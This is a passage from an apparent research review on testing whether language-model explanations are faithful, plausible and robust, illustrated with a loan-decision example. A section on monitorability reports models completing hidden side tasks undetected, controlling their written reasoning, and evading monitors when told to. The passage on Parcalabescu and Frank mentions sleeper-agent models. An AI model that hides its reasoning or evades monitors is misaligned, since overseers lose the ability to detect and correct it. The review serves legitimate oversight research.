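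They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and it is fairly easy to meet. A network that receives garbled input will probably fail at two unrelated tasks at about the same time. T5 also wrote its explanation after its answer, so a garbled answer could have spoiled the explanation. If the bank's model decided by postcode but always gave debts as the reason, it would still pass, because enough noise would ruin both its decisions and its explanations.

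Cases where the answer changes but the text still makes sense are more informative. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, showed eight models factual questions along with a document that gave a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The two chains of thought were still very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

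In one case, the document said that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with this once and rejected it once. Both times, it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught the guitar.

This looks like an explanation that stays the same while the decision changes, which would fail the test of Wiegreffe and colleagues. But before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Those phrases may contain the model's reason for choosing one answer over the other. The remaining text is mostly background facts, which one would expect to match, so the similarity scores probably understate how much the reasoning changed.

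### Scoring the stability of prose

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the robustness of prose explanations with a single number. Four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters explained product recommendations to 20 invented customers of an online shop. The researchers then altered each customer's history in five ways, such as adding random purchases, shuffling the order or removing details, at five levels of severity. They kept the recommended product the same and told the model in the prompt which product to explain.

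The score compares the explanations before and after the change:

robustness = a₁ × meaning + a₂ × keywords + a₃ × structure + a₄ × length.

The weights a₁ to a₄ add up to 1. Meaning gets the highest weight and keywords the second highest, but the paper does not give the values. The four parts are simpler than their names suggest. "Meaning" compares how often each word appears in the two texts, "keywords" is the share of important words found in both, "structure" is the BLEU score, and "length" compares their lengths.

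These measures have the same weakness as comparisons with human-written explanations. Suppose the bank's model first writes "The debts are too high for the income." Later it writes either "The debts are not too high for the income" or "This applicant already owes more than someone on £24,000 can repay." With equal weights, for simplicity, the scores would be:

| Later explanation | Meaning | Keywords | Structure | Length | Average |
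|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the original | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gives the same reason in new words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Actual scores were close to 0.5 for all four models, from 0.492 for the two smallest to 0.532 for the largest. Structure was the least stable part, at 0.369 in the paper's text (the averages in its table give 0.378). The severity of the change made little difference. The average score fell 1.7%, from 0.533 for the mildest changes to 0.524 for the most severe.

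Zhang and colleagues take the small decline as a sign that the models focus on a customer's main preferences. A simpler interpretation is that most of the difference between the texts had nothing to do with the changes to the history. The paper doesn't report how similar two explanations of an unchanged history were. If those explanations also scored about 0.53, the models would have been almost perfectly robust, and the score would mainly reflect how much the models vary their wording.

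Some of the changes should also have affected the explanation. At the highest severity, one of them replaced up to half of a customer's purchases with products from other categories. An explanation that mentioned the new purchases would score lower even though it was accurate. The researchers say that a score near 0.5 isn't a failure, because explanations should respond when preferences really change.

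### Stability of ranked words

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, reports far more stable explanations, but these are ranked lists of words rather than prose written by the models. To make each list, the researchers removed one word at a time from a text and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original label fell. They then ranked the words by the size of that fall, largest first.

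They then introduced typos, deleted or shuffled words, swapped in synonyms, or translated the text into German and back. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top word changed. Across 64,800 cases of sorting news stories and judging reviews, the average rates were:

| Models | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (older models with about 0.1 billion parameters) | 0.470 |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.149 |
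| Qwen 14B | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 |

The rates were similar in the cases where the label stayed the same. BERT's label stayed the same 99% of the time, but its top word changed in almost half of those cases. For the larger models, synonyms and translation changed the top word about 2% of the time, while deleting words changed it 19.8% of the time.

Part of that last figure isn't a sign of instability, because a deleted word can't stay at the top. The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so random deletion would remove the top word in up to about 12% of cases.

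The larger models' advantage may also come partly from the method's habit of breaking ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no difference, all the words tie and the method picks the leftmost one every time. The explanation would then look stable even though the method had found no important word. The check on unchanged labels does not rule this out.

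So the study supports the view that larger models give steadier word rankings, though the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. It doesn't show that larger models' prose explanations are steadier. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable explanation can be "stably misleading".

### How strong is the change?

The studies above vary the severity of a change by the number of edits, which is a poor guide to whether the change should matter. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) instead rates each change from 0 to 3 by how much it interferes with the model's written reasoning. The examples here use the reasoning from the loan refusal: "The applicant earns £24,000. The debts are £9,000. Debts above a third of income are too high. The loan should be refused."

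| Strength | Effect of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the meaning, or does not interfere with the reasoning | "The applicant's income is £24,000" |
| 1 | Might interfere, but does not remove support for the answer | The income becomes £25,000, so the debts are still above a third |
| 2 | Weakens or removes support for the answer without clearly favouring another | "Debts above a third of income are sometimes acceptable" |
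| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another available answer | The debts become £900 and the last sentence recommends approval |

One person rated 96 changes to questions and 96 changes to chains of thought. A second person rated a small sample, and the two agreed well overall, with a weighted kappa of 0.855 for questions and 0.649 for chains of thought. But they agreed much less on changes to chains of thought that the first person had rated 1 or 2, with a kappa of 0.192.

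Le and colleagues then compared three automatic measures with the first person's ratings:

| Measure | Correlation for reasoning | Correlation for questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| Embedding distance | −0.056 | −0.096 |
| Change in how predictable the text is | −0.283 | 0.066 |

Embedding distance fails because it ignores the context. One question was about what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove. Changing "bacon is a type of meat" to "bacon is a type of vegetable" alters the meaning a lot but has little bearing on whether the bacon burns. The LLM judge is given the question and the reasoning, as the human rater was.

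The researchers applied the judge to the mistakes that Tutek and colleagues had put into chains of thought. More than half were weak, with a strength of 0 or 1, and for most of the models, fewer than 10% were strong. Each mistake changed one sentence and left the rest alone, including any sentence that stated the answer. If the bank changed the debts to £900 in this way, the reasoning would still end with "The loan should be refused."

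Weak changes can make a model look unfaithful when it is not. Suppose an experimenter adds 100 mistakes to the loan model's reasoning: 60 weak, 30 moderate and 10 strong. A model that follows its reasoning perfectly should keep its answer after all 60 weak mistakes. If the test counts every unchanged answer as a failure, that model can score no more than 40%. Weak mistakes may also partly explain why adding a mistake usually changed fewer answers than unlearning did. The problem is less clear-cut for Lanham and colleagues' original version of the test, in which the model rewrites everything after the mistake.

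Le and colleagues therefore calculate a separate flip rate for each strength s:

FR(s) = changes of strength s that alter the answer / all changes of strength s.

FR(3) measures responsive self-consistency and should be high because the answer ought to change. FR(0) measures robust self-consistency and should be low because the answer ought to stay the same. The overall score is FR(3) − FR(0). "Robust" here describes the model's answer rather than its explanation, so this is a fifth use of the word.

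Le and colleagues tested four fairly small, older models on four sets of questions. Strong changes to the question usually changed the answer, but in many cases changes of strength 0 also did so more than 20% of the time. Changes of strength 0 to the reasoning hardly ever changed the answer, but strong ones often didn't change it either. On the harder school science questions, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after 84% of strong changes to the question but only 29% of strong changes to the reasoning. They conclude that models should only be compared under the same type of change.

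The figures for reasoning may be low partly because Tutek and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way with or without a chain of thought. The figures are also less certain because strong changes to the reasoning were rare.

A high FR(0) for questions can arise because the model makes mistakes or because its written reasoning omits something that affects its answers. In one question, the model correctly answered that a litre of feathers has less mass than a litre of iron nails, but when the nails became two litres, it mistakenly answered that the feathers have more mass. The loan model's written reasoning never mentions the postcode. The judge rates each change against that reasoning, so a new postcode would probably get a rating of 0. If the new postcode led to an approval, the flip would count against the model's robustness in the same way as the mistake about feathers.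 The bank's auditor would have to look at which weak changes altered the decision, since the flip rate alone would not show that one of them was the postcode.

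## How unevenly are the three properties evaluated, and why?

Few papers measure all three properties. Most of the evidence for this comes from reviews of explainable AI, a wider field that also covers other kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps on images and scores for individual words.

### Reviews of explainable AI

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers that appeared at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these:

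- 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable;
- 58% measured the quality of the explanations in some way;
- 22% included a study with users.

A paper could include both measurements and a user study. Experts in the relevant subject took part in only 23% of the user studies, which comes to about 5% of all the papers.

Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into 12 properties. Faithfulness roughly matches their "correctness", plausibility their "coherence" (agreement with what people already know and believe), and robustness their "continuity" (similar inputs get similar explanations). Of the 181 papers that took measurements, 73 measured only one of the 12 properties, often coherence, and 56 measured two. So at most 52 papers, or 17% of the 312, measured faithfulness, plausibility and robustness together.

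Evaluation improved slowly over the period, as the share of papers with measurements rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, though user studies stayed at around 20%. An earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of them. But these figures are now mainly of historical interest, because only 12% of the 312 papers dealt with text explanations and all of them predate today's chatbots.

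Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, counted metrics instead. In a search that ran to January 2025, they found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups aim directly at faithfulness and 12 at plausibility. Only two groups check whether an explanation stays the same when someone asks for it again.

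These figures count the metrics researchers have invented, not how often they use them. Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that only applied an existing metric and studies that relied on human judges. A property may have many metrics because nobody has found a good way to measure it. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a method produces an explanation for every input, so that property needs few metrics.

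According to the review, researchers had used only two of the 41 groups on prose explanations, and no group was specific to prose. This looks like an undercount. Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test, Lanham and colleagues' corrupted chains of thought, and CC-SHAP all date from 2023. Dembinsky and colleagues found most of their sources by starting from existing reviews and working back through reference lists, which could easily miss tests that those reviews had not cited. Research on language models' own explanations seems to have developed somewhat separately from the rest of explainable AI.

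Dembinsky and colleagues also list 30 earlier reviews and give the criteria used in 16 of them. Of those 16, 14 include faithfulness under some name, but only nine clearly include robustness or stability. A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), says that evaluations of explanations usually focus on plausibility and faithfulness, and doesn't list robustness alongside them.

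### Nine recent papers

The two large reviews aren't specific to language models, and both stop before most of the recent work. The table below lists nine papers from 2025 and 2026. Earlier sections mention all of them except *LExT* (2025), which scores models separately on the faithfulness and plausibility of their explanations for two sets of medical questions. The papers are examples rather than a representative sample, so the table can't show how common each kind of test is.

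| Paper | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues (2025) | Changing facts in the question | – | – |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | Planting hints | – | – |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) | Unlearning reasoning steps | – | – |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) | Predicting the model's answers | – | – |
| *LExT* (2025) | Its own faithfulness score | Its own plausibility score | – |
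| Sun (2026) | Automatic tests | Ratings by people | – |
| Wardatzky and colleagues (2026) | – | Ratings by people and LLM judges | – |
| Shergadwala (2026) | – | – | Repeating the same check |
| Zhang and colleagues, *RobustExplain* (2026) | – | – | Altering customers' purchase histories |

None of the nine papers covers all three properties. A paper that introduces a new test may reasonably concentrate on it, but this makes it hard for a bank to choose a model. The bank would have to combine a faithfulness score for one model with a robustness score for another, and the two papers would probably have used different questions.

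### Disagreement about categories

Surveys also disagree about which property a test measures. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, survey methods for explaining language models and count stability under small changes to the input as a sign of faithfulness. So does Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, who calls robustness a "criterion" but places it under faithfulness. The two larger reviews make it a category of its own:

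| What researchers do | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Herrera | Palikhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with a person's | Coherence | Plausibility | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Make a small change to the input | Continuity | Continuity | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Switch to another version of the model | Consistency | Not a criterion | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |

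The choice of category affects the results. If the bank's model gives debts as the reason for every refusal, its explanation will stay the same when the bank corrects a few typing errors on the form. Palikhe and colleagues' scheme counts this in favour of faithfulness, even if the real reason was the postcode. In the scheme used by Dembinsky and colleagues, it counts towards continuity, and the explanation can still fail on faithfulness.

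The surveys conflict most directly over the last row. Palikhe and colleagues describe a test in which researchers train a smaller model to imitate the original. They calculate how important each feature of the input is to each model, then correlate the two sets of scores:

model consistency = ρ(scores from the original model, scores from the smaller model).

A high correlation counts as a sign of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues reject agreement between models as a criterion, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. For example, the bank's smaller model might reproduce the original's decisions using the applicant's occupation instead of the postcode, if the two usually go together in the bank's records. Faithful explanations of the two models would then differ, and the test would wrongly treat the difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. Training the smaller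 model to imitate the original makes it more likely that both use the same reasons, but doesn't guarantee it.

The word "consistency" adds to the confusion. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs get the same explanation, while Herrera uses it to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations.

### No true explanation to compare with

The lack of a true explanation to compare against is probably the main reason there are so many competing tests of faithfulness. But it can't be why researchers pay less attention to robustness, because a robustness test only compares a model's explanations with each other.

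It may also have pushed researchers towards plausibility, since people's explanations are fairly easy to collect. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the most common group of metrics, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a known answer. Sometimes researchers know the answer because they built the data around a particular rule. In other cases, the "known answer" is what human annotators thought was important, so the score tends to reflect plausibility.

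Such a score can penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose the loan model's explanation correctly lists the postcode as a reason for the refusal, but the loan officer who prepared the reference marked only income and debts. The explanation would get a low score because it includes the postcode. Inspecting explanations by eye has the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation that looks wrong may come from a faulty explanation method, or it may correctly describe a model that reasons badly.

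### Access and cost

Researchers' access to a model affects which faithfulness tests they can use. Mitsuhashi and colleagues could study only models with public weights, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could include commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Access doesn't explain why a study would skip a whole property, though, because researchers can test all three using only a model's answers and explanations. In the general review by Dembinsky and colleagues, every metric for continuity requires changing the input or the model, but text input is easy to change. The bank could reword a loan form without any special access.

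Cost is a better explanation for the shortage of user studies, especially those with experts, but it isn't the only one. Nauta and colleagues also report complaints that online platforms pay participants badly and that the results of user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable".

However, the effort required does not explain why robustness gets less attention than faithfulness. Submitting a loan form ten more times would take fewer responses than the 50 that Matton and colleagues collected per question to test faithfulness. A careful robustness study would also need to check whether the model's basis for deciding had changed, which would take more work, but most studies don't do this anyway.

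### Metrics made for highlighted words

Many metrics date from when explanations were usually highlighted or scored words. The survey by Palikhe and colleagues covers chains of thought and explanations that models write, but every plausibility metric it describes applies to individual words of the input.

One of these metrics, from Ding and Koehn, uses subject-verb agreement. When a model continues "The debts on the form" with "are", the explanation passes if it gives "debts" a higher importance score than "form", because the plural noun "debts" calls for "are". When the model wrongly chooses "is", the explanation passes if "form" has the higher score, because the singular noun presumably caused the error.

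This is a neat test for word scores, but it has no obvious equivalent for a paragraph of prose. Calling it a test of plausibility is also odd, because no person judges the explanation. When the model makes a mistake, an explanation scores well if it identifies the cause, which seems closer to faithfulness.

The figures from Dembinsky and colleagues also show this legacy. Of their 41 groups of metrics, 25 work on scores for input features, whereas researchers had used two on prose. The review suggests that another 15 could work on prose, but nobody had shown that they do.

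The legacy probably hinders research on robustness most, because two pieces of prose are much harder to compare than two lists of scores. It matters less than it used to for faithfulness, because researchers have developed hint tests, corruption tests and other methods specifically for prose.

### Different purposes

People also want explanations for different reasons. Herrera lists four uses for them: helping people judge how far to trust an answer, finding faults in a model, complying with the law, and helping users understand and respond to decisions. A developer looking for a fault needs a faithful explanation. A film service that wants customers to enjoy its recommendations may care more about whether they like the explanations.

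Herrera uses a hypothetical example of a refused loan, in which Shapley values measure how much each item contributed to the decision. Negative values count against approval.

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Credit score of 580 | −0.35 |
| Income of $25,000 | −0.25 |
| Existing debt of $10,000 | −0.15 |
| Length of employment | +0.10 |

The explanation for the applicant covers credit score, income and employment but leaves out debt, which accounts for a fifth of the total weight against approval (0.15 out of 0.75), more than employment does. Herrera presents the explanation as an example of what language models do well, because an ordinary person can understand and act on it.

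The explanation may be good enough for an applicant who wants to know what to improve, but it has a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know everything that counted against the applicant. It also includes a prediction that an income of around $43,000 would probably lead to approval. The applicant might find this the most useful part, and an auditor could check it by resubmitting the form with that income.

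In the nine recent papers, the property evaluated fits the paper's purpose fairly well. Chua and Evans wanted to know whether people could rely on a model's reasoning to oversee it, so they tested whether the reasoning disclosed the influence of a hint. Wardatzky and colleagues were interested in how people receive explanations of recommendations, so they collected ratings. Purpose doesn't fully explain the choice, though, because Zhang and colleagues also studied recommendations in *RobustExplain* but measured stability.

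Many purposes also require more than one property. A US lender's notice must give the actual reasons for a refusal, and it is of little use if the applicant can't understand them. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest prioritizing faithfulness, then robustness, then plausibility, though this rough order may vary with the setting. They put faithfulness first because an explanation that doesn't have to be accurate could contain anything.

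Purpose is therefore the most convincing explanation for why some researchers evaluate faithfulness and others plausibility. It explains less about robustness, which would matter to nearly all of these users. The difficulty of comparing two pieces of prose is probably a bigger obstacle to evaluating robustness.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers who want to oversee AI systems often care about a narrower property called monitorability, which is whether a monitor can catch particular kinds of behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The monitor is often another language model.

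Suppose the bank wants to catch every decision in which the postcode played a part. In one case, the model's reasoning is "Many people in this postcode fail to repay, and the applicant has changed jobs too often", but the job changes had no effect on the decision. The reasoning is partly unfaithful, yet the monitor can still catch the use of the postcode. In another case, the reasoning accurately describes the large effects of income and debts but omits a small effect of the postcode. This reasoning might do well on a general test of faithfulness, but the monitor would miss the postcode's effect.

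To measure monitorability, the bank needs cases in which it already knows whether the behaviour occurred. Suppose the postcode affected 40 out of 1,000 decisions. If the monitor flags 30 of those 40, along with 12 of the other 960, then:

- catch rate = 30 / 40 = 75%;
- false alarm rate = 12 / 960 = 1.25%.

Neither rate shows whether the reasoning was accurate about anything else. The results also depend on the monitor. A more capable monitor might catch 35 of the 40 cases from the same reasoning, even though the reasoning would be no more faithful.

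### What developers publish

AI companies describe the tests they run on a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic said in its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Later cards put more emphasis on monitoring.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on reasoning faithfulness. It does have one on "chain-of-thought controllability", which is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested, both at this and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company took these results as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The evidence does seem weak, because a model that can control its reasoning in a test may not do so in ordinary use. Anthropic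 has since released Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed its system card in November.

OpenAI measures monitorability more directly. In some tests it doesn't interfere with what the monitor sees, and in others it encourages the model to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models.

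In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI wrote that Astra models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. OpenAI had not seen the model hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it described preserving monitorability as a core research goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

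These tests can help a developer catch serious misbehaviour, but they are little help to the bank's auditor. A monitor might reliably catch a model trying to evade its safeguards, while the same model's explanations for refusing loans still left out the postcode. To discover that omission, the auditor would need to test the loan explanations themselves.

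## Do different faithfulness tests give the same verdict?

Faithfulness tests often give conflicting verdicts on the same model, and sometimes on the same chain of thought. Even a single test can give quite different results depending on who or what does the scoring.

### One test, three scorers

A hint test needs a way to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young applied three different classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, in which 12 models had switched to the answer that a hint suggested.

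- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", called 74.4% of them faithful.
- The same search, followed by a vote among three LLM judges on the cases it had missed, called 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, called 69.7% faithful.

The tests differ mainly in whether an explanation must rely on a hint or only mention it. In Young's example, a model writes that a professor suggested B, then that it also arrives at B after analysing the chemistry. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the professor's opinion is presented as incidental.

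Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems closer to faithfulness. Every model in the data had changed its answer to match the hint, so a claim to have reached that answer independently is probably false. Suppose the bank's loan model refuses an application, then approves it when the form includes a note from a senior colleague. If it writes "A colleague would approve this, and having checked the figures, so would I", it has mentioned the note but denied its influence. Someone monitoring the model might still find the mention sufficient, since they can learn from it that the note was there.

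The gap between the classifiers depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Search plus judges | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

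(The table omits the keyword search on its own because Young's figures for it by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%.)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. For the sycophancy hints, the verdicts were:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Search plus judges: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Search plus judges: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 |

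The two agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. The search plus judges said "faithful" 97.2% of the time and Sonnet 53.9% of the time. Two classifiers that said "faithful" that often but at random would agree on

0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

of the cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

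Nearly all the disagreements run in one direction. Of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet classified as faithful, the search plus judges classified all but two the same way. Given how often each classified cases as faithful, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. The apparent lack of agreement therefore comes from Sonnet applying a stricter standard to the same evidence, rather than from random disagreement.

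For hints in attached data, by contrast, only Sonnet gave the verdict "faithful" in 297 cases, and only the search plus judges did in 151. In one of Young's examples, a model refers to the "expected format" of the answer. Sonnet counted this as a reference to the hint, while the keyword search found nothing. Sonnet was more lenient here, perhaps too lenient, since few readers would learn from those words that the question came with its answer attached.

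The difference in strictness varied between models, so the two methods also ranked them differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the search plus judges, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 94.8% to 74.8%. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, and both put Seed-1.6-Flash last. Part of the change in ranking may reflect which hints swayed each model, because a model swayed mostly by other people's opinions would lose most under Sonnet.

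Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with, so the study shows how much the choice of classifier matters but not which one is right.

Scoring methods agree much more closely when they don't require interpreting text. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of chains of thought in different languages, scored the effect of each intervention in three ways. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67, and two of the scores, the change in probability and the change in log probability, ranked the chains of thought almost identically. But all three scores are calculated from the same change in the model's answer, so their agreement doesn't show that the intervention was a good test.

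### Several tests, the same models

Until 2023, researchers had tried each faithfulness test on different models and questions, so nobody could tell whether the tests agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests, along with their own CC-SHAP, on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are the shares of e-SNLI examples that passed six of the tests, for three of the models:

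| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a word | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Planting a hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Adding a mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 100% |

Llama 2 7B's scores for chains of thought run from 1% to 58%, and its score for post-hoc explanations is 65%. With 100 examples, sampling error could move a score near 50% by about 10 points either way. The researchers also found that most tests gave noticeably different results when repeated, because the models wrote new explanations each time. Neither source of error comes close to explaining the 57-point gap among the chain-of-thought scores.

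The tests gave conflicting results on whether training Llama 2 7B for conversation made its explanations more faithful. Its scores rose on the hints and paraphrasing tests but fell on the other four.

GPT-2's scores suggest that the tests disagree partly because some pass a model whose answer never changes and others fail it. GPT-2, a weak model that got only 37% of these questions right, hardly ever changed its answer when the experimenters planted a hint or edited its reasoning. A model that never changes its answer passes the paraphrasing test, which requires the answer to stay the same. It also passes the hint test as Parcalabescu and Frank scored it, since they counted an unchanged answer as a pass, whereas Chua and Evans left such cases out. But it fails early answering, filler and adding a mistake, which all require the answer to change. GPT-2's five chain-of-thought scores therefore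 reflect how rarely its answers change, which has little to do with what its explanations contain.

The same pattern holds across the 11 models, where the published e-SNLI scores for early answering and paraphrasing have a correlation of about −0.91. Both tests seem to largely measure how easily a model changes its answer, but they score this in opposite directions.

Comparing tests on individual examples is more informative than comparing their averages, because two tests could give a model the same average while passing different explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP agreed most often with the word-insertion test, but the correlation between the two reached 0.1 in only 23 of 55 combinations of model and task and never exceeded 0.42. With 100 examples, unrelated tests would reach 0.1 about one time in six, so the two tests do agree, but only weakly.

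*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness metrics on explanations from four models. On ECQA, the collection of everyday-knowledge questions, the metrics gave different verdicts on an average of 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. One metric was more lenient, but that explains only part of the disagreement. On average, 104 explanations per model passed only the lenient metric and 46 passed only the strict one. If the metrics differed only in strictness, as was nearly the case for Young's sycophancy hints, almost no explanations would have passed only the strict one.

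### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation reflects the process inside the model that produced the answer.
2. The existing tests look only at outputs, meaning the answers and explanations that a model gives to various inputs.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
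4. So a model can pass the tests even if its explanations don't reflect its internal process.

In their view, passing a test shows only that a model is self-consistent, meaning that what it says about its answer agrees with how it behaves. They say the same of CC-SHAP, although they think it gets somewhat closer to the model's workings.

To support the third premise, Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model might use separate parameters to answer a question and to explain the answer. They also mention "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Such a model could give consistent outputs through any number of tests. They compare output tests to a police interrogation, which may take hours to expose an inconsistency, and hope that tests of a model's internals could work more like a lie detector.

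Siegel and colleagues reply that output tests do reveal something about the internal process. If researchers change one part of the input and the model's probabilities shift, they learn that its reasoning depends on that part, at least in this context. They can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence.

The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Siegel and colleagues are right about failed tests and Parcalabescu and Frank are right about passed ones. If changing the postcode reliably changes the decision and the explanation never mentions the postcode, the explanation omits a cause, whatever is going on inside the model. But an explanation that correctly reports the postcode's effect may still leave out the effect of the applicant's age, which nobody thought to change.

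Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness. That claim is too strong for tests such as early answering, because a model's written reasoning can be accurate even if the model didn't need to write it down.

Tests that look inside a model can also be unreliable. Siegel and colleagues give the example of a method meant to find what a model knows from its activations. Later work showed that it often picks up features unrelated to knowledge. Passing an internal test is as provisional as passing any other. Siegel and colleagues suggest that measuring faithfulness well may require both internal and output tests.

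Another response is to accept the label and value self-consistency for its own sake. *Position* (2026) treats several chain-of-thought faithfulness tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to do better on them. In the paper's own test, the model's explanation identifies the decisive factors, and the experimenters use them to build an altered question and see whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. If the loan model's explanation gives the debts as the decisive factor, reducing them should lead to an approval. Such consistency would be useful to an applicant even if it revealed nothing about the model's parameters. But because the factors come from the model's explanation, the test would never check the effect of a postcode that the explanation didn't mention.

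### Incomplete or unfaithful?

The sharpest disagreement is between the hint test and tests that edit the reasoning or the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The test labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful for every kind of hint. They then ran two other tests on the chains of thought that had failed.

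The filler test replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts a chain of thought as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the chains of thought passed, and as many as 60% did for Llama 3.2 3B. Of that model's chains of thought that could be judged by the unlearning test, at least half passed, whichever questions and hints the researchers used. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on filler and poorly on unlearning, while the Llama models did the reverse. In a follow-up with two larger models, up to 72% of the failures passed the filler test.

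The passes on the unlearning test warrant some caution because Mitsuhashi and colleagues found side effects in one of these models, Llama 3 8B. The two tests also cover largely different cases. A chain of thought passes the filler test if the answer changes without the reasoning, but the unlearning test applies only if the answer stays the same without it. This may explain part of the contrast between Gemma and the Llama models.

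The filler results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the hint test was wrong. Suppose the loan model approves an application after seeing the colleague's note, with the reasoning "The applicant has a steady job. The debts are manageable. The loan should be approved." Three tests might give these results:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | The reasoning never mentions the note | Unfaithful |
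| Filler | With dots in place of the reasoning, the model refuses the loan | Faithful |
| Paraphrasing | With the reasoning reworded, the model still approves | Faithful |

Each verdict is a correct answer to its own question. The decision depended on the reasoning, and the reasoning left out the note.

Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful because a few sentences can't describe the huge number of operations in a model's computation. An earlier forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, makes a similar point about people, who also leave factors out when they explain their decisions and aren't expected to include them all.

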